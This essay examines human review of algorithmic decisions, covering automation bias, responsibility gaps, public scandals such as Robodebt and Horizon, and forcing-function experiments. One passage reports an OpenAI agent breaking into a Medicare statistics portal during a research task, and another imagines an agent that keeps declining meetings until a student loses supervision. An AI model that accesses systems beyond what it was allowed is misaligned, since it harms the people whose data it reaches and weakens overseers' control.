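A conscientious reviewer can increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose the benefits program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The official catches 10 of the errors but also rejects 19 of the 950 correct recommendations (2%), perhaps out of algorithm aversion. That leaves 40 of the program's errors plus 19 of her own, so the agency makes 59 wrong decisions instead of 50.

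To break even, she would have to catch 19 of the 50 errors, or 38%. In general, let e be the program's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of right recommendations that she rejects. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

If she keeps rejecting 2% of right recommendations, the catch rate she needs rises steeply as the program improves.

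| Program's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she adds | Share of errors she must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 8% |
| 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 20 | About 20 | 98% |
| 10 | About 20 | Impossible |

A reviewer who was useful when the agency bought the program may therefore do harm after the agency upgrades it, even if she is as good at her job as before.

Counting errors in this way treats them all as equally bad, which is a moral choice. Suppose the program's 50 errors were all wrongful refusals, and the official's 19 were payments to people who weren't entitled to them. She would then have prevented 10 wrongful refusals to sick people but made 19 mistaken payments. If the agency thinks a wrongful refusal is at least twice as bad as a mistaken payment, it should keep her, even though she raises the total number of errors.

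### When checklists help

Skilled people forget simple things under pressure, and a rule can remind them without interfering with harder judgements. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Before cutting, for example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and checks whether the patient has had antibiotics. Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%.

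Hospitals in Ontario saw little of the expected benefit when they adopted surgical checklists. David Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the change. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be chance, and complications hardly changed. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably ticked the boxes without really doing the checks.

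Perfunctory use is a plausible explanation, though not the only one. Ontario's patients were already much less likely to die than those in the first study, so a checklist could prevent fewer deaths. The eight hospitals in the first study had also received training and attention from researchers. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes at the same time could have produced part of the early success.

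Some items on the checklist need little judgement. Giving antibiotics on time is right for nearly every patient who needs them, so a team gains little by debating it before each operation. Other items require the surgeon to think about the particular patient and tell the team what might go wrong. A nurse can tick that box whether the surgeon describes a difficult artery or just says "nothing special", and the records will look the same. The Ontario result gives hospitals a reason to check what happens in the operating room, but it is a poor reason to abandon the checklist, because a team without one might forget the antibiotics.

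### What accuracy leaves out

Someone has to decide what counts as a right answer before any of these comparisons can be made. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm could be used to reduce crime or to jail fewer people. The choice between these aims depends on how many people a society is willing to jail to prevent a crime, which no prediction can settle. *Judging facts, judging norms* points out that courts use factual predictions about reoffending to reach normative judgements about bail and sentencing. A judge who accepts that a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending must still decide whether that justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted.

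The goal of a decision can also shift without anyone intending it. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that relying too much on quantifiable data changes the nature of a decision. The benefits program changes its decision in this way if it checks only whether claimants attended their assessments.

People can also notice a fact that nobody planned for. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who championed formulas over clinical impressions, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows the professor has just broken his leg should overrule the formula. The hospital letter is a fact of this kind. But people often think they have found such a fact when they haven't. The bail judges did no better than chance when they overrode the algorithm, though the best 10% seem to have found real exceptions.

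A claimant may also want reasons. A program can print "missed assessment" on a letter, and that may be the true reason it recommended refusal. But the claimant needs someone who can hear her answer, see that it matters and change the decision. An official can fail at this too, by inventing a respectable explanation for a refusal he never thought about, but the claimant can press him on it in a way she can't press a program.

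Reuben Binns's *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) bases the case for human involvement on individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. A program that learns from past claims has to generalise, and more data about a claimant only puts her in a smaller group. Individual justice also conflicts with consistency, as it did in the early years of the Dutch student grants.

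*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a way to narrow the conflict. It proposes that anyone assessing a data-driven rule consider how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is and how much harm a mistake could do. A program that recommends films can therefore treat people as members of a group, while one that stops a sick person's income needs a much better reason to treat them that way.

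Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a program can reach the right decision about someone and still not give them the respect they are owed. She draws on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are moral agents. She thinks a defendant facing life in prison deserves a human judge who understands what the sentence means for that particular life and takes responsibility for deciding it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. An official who merely passes on a program's conclusion doesn't do it, and she argues that an AI system can't, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

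Susienka goes too far when she writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". If nine in ten similar patients recover after an operation, a doctor who ignored this would be treating her patient badly. But the doctor can't learn from the recovery rate what this patient fears or what risks she would accept, and taking these seriously is part of what Susienka means by respect.

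Susienka's argument is most convincing for judges and doctors, who already have duties to the person in front of them, and less so for a fixed speeding fine. It also doesn't justify every decision process that includes a human. If an official confirms a program's refusal in four seconds, the claimant receives no more recognition than if the process were fully automated. Susienka accepts this, and doubts that giving someone the power to override software is enough. She also concedes that people who have suffered from biased judges might reasonably prefer an AI, and that a society might sometimes decide the loss is worth bearing.

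She also argues that someone who has to apply a law in particular cases keeps facing the question of whether the law is good. An official who has personally refused twenty people because they were in hospital may start asking why the rule has no exception for them. If a program issues the refusals, that pressure for reform has to come from others, most likely the claimants.

### Whether people have a right to a human decision

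Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She lists the legal scholar Aziz Huq among the advocates of such a right, but in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq argues that none of the usual justifications supports a general right. He focuses on governments that give people benefits or coerce them.

Accuracy is one justification for human judgement, but Huq gives a counterexample. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his view that the answer to flawed automation should be "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". His argument is strong where the aim is clear and someone can check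 the result, as when a crew digs up a pipe. In Dane County, though, accuracy was a reason to keep the judge.

Others defend the right because they think people should be able to take part in decisions about them and offer reasons. Huq doesn't think this interest supports a general right either. A claimant could upload her hospital letter to a program that takes hospital stays into account, and this might serve her better than giving it to an official with forty files. But the program can handle only the kinds of reason its designers prepared it for, so someone who missed her assessment because she was looking after a neighbour's children during a fire may have no way to enter that reason.

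Huq also rejects the argument that machine decisions are wrong because they are not individual or reasoned enough. People choose a program's data and its goal, so he thinks the dispute is really about when humans get involved, not whether they do. That is a fair answer for a rule that legislators meant to apply to everyone alike, but it works less well for a law that excuses people with a "good reason", because the program's designers have to guess the reasons in advance. Huq also considers wider effects on society, including on who holds power, and finds that they provide no general basis for a right to a human decision.

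He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and would also protect privacy, equality and due process. In statistics, a calibrated program's probabilities match what happens, so about 90% of the claimants it rates as 90% likely to be ineligible really are. Such a right would help many people at once, because a court could order an agency to fix a program that was wrong about thousands of them. It would do less for the woman with the hospital letter, because even a perfectly calibrated program could give her a 90% chance of being ineligible when she was one of the 10% who were eligible.

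Appealing to a person could help her, but appeals can make decisions worse overall. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical case in which wealthy parents object to low grades that their children deserved. If human reviewers give in, more grades will be wrong. The official in the worked example added errors in the same way. Appeals also help only the people who make them, and Engstrom notes that challenges to individual benefits decisions do little to fix problems across a whole system.

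Still, a person sometimes finds what the system missed. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one discovered the error until one conscientious official looked into the result. A statistical audit might eventually have found that the program made such mistakes, but Taylor needed housing before then.

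Huq and Susienka disagree less about the disability case than their conclusions suggest. Huq thinks machines could feasibly decide welfare claims, because agencies handle many similar ones and have plenty of past data. But he also thinks governments should not use machines for decisions that involve ethical or morally charged judgements, or where there is nothing suitable to predict. A program can check whether the woman attended her assessment. Most people could easily say whether her time in hospital excuses her absence, but other claimants will have stranger and more doubtful reasons, and even on Huq's view a person should probably judge those.

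## Who answers when a delegated decision causes harm

Suppose the official confirms the program's refusal, and the woman who was in hospital falls behind on her rent and loses her home. She may want an explanation, an apology, compensation or the dismissal of whoever was at fault, and a different person or body may owe her each of these. The critics conclude that she gets no answer, because everyone involved points to a clearance that someone else gave.

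### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and either knew the relevant facts or was in a position to know them. Being in a position to know counts because people can be to blame for their own ignorance. An official who had time to open a hospital letter and didn't bother can't excuse herself by saying she never read it.

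Delegation can split control and knowledge among several people. The programmer decided what happens to claimants who miss an assessment, but had never heard of this woman. The official had the letter in front of her, but only ten minutes to review the file. The manager set the caseload without knowing how the program treats hospital stays. Each can truthfully say they lacked some of the control or knowledge needed to prevent the refusal, although together they had all of it.

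When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to decide who is responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it predates computers. It is hardest when every contribution looks reasonable. Imagine that a clerk records a hospital stay as "no contact", a designer assumes that people who can't be contacted have no excuse, and a manager stops phone checks because they rarely change a decision. Together, these choices cause sick people to be refused, but it is hard to say which of the three should have foreseen that.

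### Whether software creates a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the computer scientist Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn make the problem worse. The operating manual for an ordinary machine sets out what it will do, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. His example of a machine that learns is a lift that changes its own settings in response to the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The operator gave no command that caused this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. The lift learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are part of how it works. Matthias concludes that nobody has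 enough control to be responsible, and he thinks it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

Matthias's argument does not cover all software. He notes that anyone can inspect and correct a program that stores its knowledge as explicit rules. A program that refuses benefits to everyone who missed an assessment works this way, so its designers can't excuse a harmful refusal by saying it surprised them.

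Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one gap out of four. They also hold that bureaucracies and companies can produce such gaps with software that learns nothing. Applied to the disability case, the four gaps look like this:

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone involved has a reasonable excuse |
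| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The official can't tell the woman why the program recommended refusal |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to a parliament, a court or citizens | A private company wrote the rule and won't disclose it |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm and are able to do it | The designer thinks hospital stays are the agency's concern |

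People who complain that "nobody answers" could mean any of these gaps, which need different remedies. A program that displays its reasons would help the official talk to the claimant, but it wouldn't make the designer care about hospital stays. Compensation from the agency might leave all four gaps open.

#### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics answer that somebody chose to use the machine. A man who lets a dangerous dog roam the streets is responsible when it bites someone, even if he couldn't predict whom, because he knew the risk and could have shut the gate. Likewise, a manager who adopts a program whose errors nobody can predict is responsible for taking that chance with other people's income. On this view, designers, managers and deployers remain responsible, and the gap is in enforcement, because investigators don't look for them, can't get the evidence or lack the power to punish them.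 Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

Other sceptics accept that sometimes nobody is to blame, and find this acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that a bridge can collapse even though its builders took every reasonable precaution. Society tolerates this as long as engineers have made the risk as low as they can, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes people have already settled what counts as reasonable care. Engineers broadly agree on that for bridges, but people are still arguing about it for AI.

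The reply about enforcement works well when the type of harm was foreseeable, as wrongful refusals are in any benefits program. It works less well for the clerk, the designer and the manager, whose choices were reasonable individually but harmful in combination. Even then, the agency's leaders can be responsible for never testing the combination.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

People often find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

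Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored a filter problem that later helped start the accident.

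Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. By that account she was at fault, but perhaps so were the people who relied on one bored person to watch an automated car for hours. Elish's concept is most useful here as a warning that a person can deserve blame without being the only one who does. Her cases show that this happens, but not how often, because she chose them to illustrate the idea.

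The official in the disability case could easily become a crumple zone. Her name is on the refusal, and the law required her presence partly to allow the agency to use the program. If a newspaper reports the case, the agency can truthfully say that a trained official made the decision.

### Permission given in advance

AI agents carry out long series of actions without asking for approval each time, so a person may have given permission weeks before the harm. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Instead, she specifies in advance what it is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must consult her. Later she reviews what it did and revises her instructions.

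Suppose the agent keeps declining meetings it ranks as unimportant, and after some weeks a student has lost all supervision. The head of the group neither chose these refusals nor knew about them, so she does not seem to be responsible under Matthias's conditions. Baum and colleagues argue that she must still answer to the student, because her role obliged her to guard against this type of harm and she could have taken precautions when she wrote the instructions. They call this strict answerability because it applies even if she did nothing wrong.

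Answering for harm means giving reasons, and whether she deserves blame depends on how good those reasons are. She may be able to show that her instructions were sensible and that nobody could have expected the result. If she never looked at what the agent was doing, she probably has no excuse. If the agent ignored adequate instructions, the company that supplied it has to answer. She and the company can both owe the student a full answer for the same harm, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to divide.

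The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected to this kind of view. He thinks people can answer for a harm only if they had a chance to respond to the reasons against causing it, and nobody has that chance when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that taking precautions against a type of harm is a way of responding to those reasons, even if the person can't foresee the particular case.

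That reply is persuasive, and it applies to older software too. A manager who adopted the benefits program because it had passed an audit still has a duty to the people it refuses. But the claimant may get nothing more than an answer. Baum and colleagues leave open who must pay compensation, and they admit that an organisation can produce impressive instructions and inspection records without controlling anything. The affected people also need a recognised right to demand an answer and the means to pursue it. Baum and colleagues conclude that an organisation should not deploy an agent that nobody can oversee in this way.

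### Three public inquiries

Public inquiries into three government scandals provide evidence of who knew what and who could have acted. None involved modern AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, the UK Post Office used faulty accounting software, and the Dutch tax office combined a harsh legal rule with a risk model that was basic by today's standards. The scandals are therefore poor tests of Matthias's claim about machines that nobody can predict, but much better tests of whether responsibility disappears when an organisation divides a decision between officials, lawyers and software.

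#### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used tax office data to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The data showed income over a whole year or period of employment, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. If a person did not supply payslips or other proof, the system spread their income evenly across the fortnights in that period.

Suppose someone works for 13 fortnights of the year and earns 1,000 dollars in each. In the other 13 she earns nothing, claims benefits and reports her income correctly. Averaging her 13,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights gives 500 dollars each, so she appears to have hidden 500 dollars every time she claimed. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight, the calculation shows an overpayment of 200 dollars for each fortnight she claimed, or 2,600 dollars in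 total, although she was entitled to every payment. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. One of those affected, Felicity de Somerville, had $11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

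Several people could have stopped the scheme. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was unlawful. But the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 stated that no change in the law was needed. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in writing that the scheme was treating people wrongly. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against some of the debts. The government did not appeal, and since the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, each ruling helped only the person who brought the case.

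Others had reasons to believe that the scheme was allowed. Officials had used income averaging for years, though with more checks. Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister, still relies on this history. He writes in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that the evidence confirms what he had said about the practice. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported on the scheme without finding it unlawful, and ministers cited that report to defend the scheme.

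The government stopped defending the debts in court in November 2019. It later agreed to refund the money and pay 112 million dollars in compensation, then a further 475 million in 2025. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reports. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct, and named two former heads of the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme.

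The royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate them. In March 2026, the NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, names them and describes the findings in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, and referred no one for criminal prosecution, as the Australian welfare organisation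 ACOSS (2026) noted.

Both findings concern people who misled those whose approval the scheme depended on. The officials and ministers who relied on those approvals may have had less to answer for than the critics suppose, because they were given false assurances. But the assurances did so much damage only because few people with authority asked for themselves whether averaging made sense. The Westminster Tradition's *Kylie Kilgour, Deputy Commissioner at the NACC*, an interview with the official who led the investigation, lists several contributing causes, none of them a property of software: ignorance of the law, failure to work with lawyers, rushed timelines and pressure from seniors.

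The investigation did only part of what public accountability requires. Kilgour heard 39 witnesses in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises this because anti-corruption hearings elsewhere in Australia have been public and still led to convictions. But the royal commission had already questioned many of the main figures in public, and the NACC's 445-page report names its witnesses.

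#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare, and parents have to pay the rest. For years the office reclaimed the whole benefit if parents could not prove they had paid their full share. A family that had fallen a few hundred euros short might have to repay tens of thousands. Officials also treated many parents as fraudsters because of small errors on their forms, and then refused them the usual repayment plans.

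From 2013 a risk model scored applications and selected some for an official to check. It learned from earlier applications and used whether a parent had Dutch nationality as one factor, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority later found to be unlawful and discriminatory. According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the officials who received the high-risk cases had no information about why the model had chosen those cases. This is what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mean by a gap in moral accountability, because an official could not have explained her suspicion to a parent. But the model only selected cases, and it was people who wrote and applied the rule that ruined the families.

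The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so an official who doubted the rule could point to a court that had approved it. Yet in 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, had advised in a memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Parliament could also have changed the law, and the court could have read it differently much earlier.

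By 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims. Many had lost their savings, homes or marriages, and authorities had taken more than a thousand children from affected families into care, although the scandal may not have caused every placement. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and it held ministers, parliament, officials and judges responsible. The government resigned the following month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and stayed in office. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax office, partly because Dutch law gives state bodies immunity when they carry out government tasks. The data protection authority fined the tax office 2.75 million euros over its use of nationality data, but the fine only moved money from one part of the state to another.

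The committee described a real case of the problem of many hands, since the legislature, the tax office and the courts each contributed to the harm and each could point to the others. The whole government's resignation fits that conclusion, but it also meant that no one had to establish what each minister had known. Palmen's memo shows that responsibility was not spread evenly, because the people who received it knew more than everyone else.

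#### The Post Office's Horizon system

The UK Post Office began introducing Horizon, accounting software from the company now called Fujitsu, in 1999. It sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, make up these shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people were convicted in cases based on Horizon data, most of them after private prosecutions by the Post Office.

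Since 2000, English courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This rule is sensible for a simple device such as a parking meter, but the subpostmasters needed records from inside Horizon to show that it was faulty, and Fujitsu held those records. Misra's lawyers asked for more data several times and still could not prove that the system was at fault.

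Fujitsu's engineers knew about some of the faults, and the Post Office's managers and lawyers could have stopped the prosecutions. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu expert had failed to tell courts about bugs the expert knew of. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting people using Horizon data, but for years it did not tell those it had already convicted about Clarke's advice. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely.

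The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and parliament overturned hundreds more by law in 2024. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive of the Post Office, lost her royal honour in 2024. Police had identified several suspects by 2025 but planned to wait for the inquiry's final report before asking prosecutors to consider charges. More than 25 years after the first branches received Horizon, no court had punished anyone responsible for the software or the prosecutions.

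The subpostmasters are perhaps the clearest example of a moral crumple zone. They operated the terminals and had to cover the losses, but they couldn't see how the software calculated its figures. Blaming them also protected Horizon's reputation, because each guilty verdict seemed to confirm that its accounts were right.

#### What the inquiries imply for the theories

In all three scandals, a lawyer had warned the organisation in writing years before it admitted the problem. Some people therefore had the knowledge and authority to act, which supports the sceptics' view that the gap was mainly in enforcement. The states paid compensation slowly, and few of the people who had ignored or concealed the warnings faced serious consequences.

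These cases show that "nobody was responsible" can be a false excuse, but not that it always is. Governments hold inquiries into scandals that are already notorious, often because someone found a damning document. Where responsibility was spread so thinly that nobody could have known, there may be no such document and no inquiry.

The three scandals also fit the critics' account of substitution better than their account of responsibility. Cabinet papers, a court's interpretation and a presumption about computers each made it easier to stop asking whether an individual debt was real. People such as Taylor and Palmen still used their ethical judgement and kept asking, but they lacked the power to change the decision, and their organisations carried on.

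### Who has the evidence

When a public agency or employer buys its software from a company, neither may have all the evidence needed to establish who is responsible. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with a legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the records to do so. A business may log what it sent to an AI service and what came back, but not which version of the model it used, what instructions the model received or what threshold turned a score into a rejection. The provider may also have updated the model since. If the benefits agency refused the woman's claim in spring and she appeals in autumn, it may be impossible to rerun her claim on the same system.

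The provider may also lack important facts. It may know how the model works in general but not how the agency set it up, or whether an official ever opened the hospital letter. The agency and the provider can each sincerely tell a court that the other has the important facts. Even if a case reaches court, the judge may order only partial disclosure. In the lawsuit over nH Predict, for example, UnitedHealth must hand over staff records but not the source code.

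*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, tests whether a provider can be liable for decisions that its customers formally make. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and received only rejections. One came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers control their own hiring decisions.

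In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that if employers had delegated the traditional task of rejecting applicants to Workday's software, Workday could be liable under the same laws as the employers. She saw no good reason to treat a delegated decision differently because software made it, since that would let employers escape discrimination law by automating. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate.

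The case shows why a rejected applicant might prefer to sue the provider. Mobley would otherwise have to bring separate claims against more than 100 employers, each of which saw only its own applicants and may not know how the software ranked them. Only Workday can compare results across its customers. In 2025 the judge ordered Workday to identify which customers had switched on certain AI features, which no applicant could have discovered alone. But each employer knows things Workday doesn't, such as whether a recruiter looked at Mobley's application before rejecting it. If the claim succeeds, the employers could still be liable, because an agent can share responsibility with the organisation it acts for.

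The people affected may depend on the company to learn that anything has happened. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there noticed the message the next day. The agency told the responsible minister's advisers on 17 September, and her office told the prime minister's office two days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at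 Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and answered questions there instead. Kwon said staff had contacted "the technical counterparties" because they saw the breach as a technical matter, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

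## Which safeguards keep people judging

An apology or a refund comes after a claimant has lost her income. An agency that wants its official to find the hospital letter before then can change what the official sees on screen, how managers organise the work, or the conditions for using the program at all. Most of the experiments test changes to the screen, because those are easy for researchers to make. Researchers seem to have tested changes in caseloads and targets much less, although these may matter more if former naviHealth employees are right about why people there stopped disagreeing with its algorithm.

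### Deciding before seeing the advice

If the official had to read the file and enter her own decision before the program showed its recommendation, she would have a reason to open the letter, and she would notice if the program then disagreed with her. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts people's mental shortcuts and makes them think a problem through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, and gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples.

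Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing set-ups with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the right ingredient. Some set-ups showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, while the forcing set-ups held the suggestion back. In one, participants had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer. In another, they saw it only if they clicked a button, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Each participant tried two set-ups.

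| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall, forcing brought no detectable gain. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% with forcing. Forcing may therefore have lost nearly as many right answers as it gained, though the difference between 72% and 67% could be due to chance. An agency might still use forcing if it thinks wrongful refusals are worse than mistaken payments.

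Participants found the forcing set-ups more complex to use. Answering first worked no better than the other two versions, so making people pause might work as well as making them decide first.

The participants were paid online workers with no stake in the meals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and none in four, all of which used experts on tasks that suited their work. Officials who know their job may therefore defer less than online workers, which would leave less deference for forcing to correct.

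Later results are mixed. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a set of proposals for American benefits agencies, cites research by Agudo and colleagues in which wrong advice had less influence on people who had already made their own judgement. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a study, with a sample of 373, in which three kinds of forcing failed in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

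*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes a writing task in which forcing people to think also failed to offset the AI's false statements. Participants who had to write their own response first found this too much effort, and they relied on the AI more when they no longer had to. The paper suggests forcing people to think only when the AI is not highly confident. That would save effort but miss mistakes the AI is confident about. The benefits program might be very confident about refusing the woman in hospital, because the record clearly shows that she missed her appointment.

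### Warnings, training and explanations

Warnings are easy to add, but there is little sign that they work. In the hiring and lending experiment, professionals who knew that a program might lead them to discriminate followed it as often as others followed a fair one. Repeated warnings can also lose their effect. *Who Does What*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians and cites findings that forcing people to think can worsen automation bias.

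Green cites research showing that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but not eliminate it. He says this is to be expected, because an agency usually buys a program because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983. The problem matters less for the hospital letter. The official needs to know that the program ignores hospital stays, but she doesn't need to predict better than it does to see that a patient on a ward couldn't attend an assessment.

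Training could help staff judge when to question a program's recommendation. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend teaching them about the program's known faults and showing them cases in which other information mattered more than its recommendation. They admit that nobody yet knows what effective training looks like. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, would start much earlier, teaching people at every level of education to examine their own motives and recognise when a decision needs ethical thought. Their proposal is theoretical, and even if it works it will take years. It also wouldn't give more time to an official who has only ten minutes for each file.

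Explanations seem to give the official something to check, but they can also make her trust the program more. *Who Does What* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. The passages that looked supportive in the skin experiment may have had a similar effect. Buçinca and colleagues' results are less clear on this point because everyone who saw a suggestion also saw an explanation.

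Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to verify. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations helped only when checking took little effort. A benefits program might explain its recommendation to refuse a claim with "assessment missed on 4 March". That is true and easy to confirm, so it might reassure the official even though the refusal is wrong. A list of documents the program had not used, with a link to the hospital letter, would be more useful to her.

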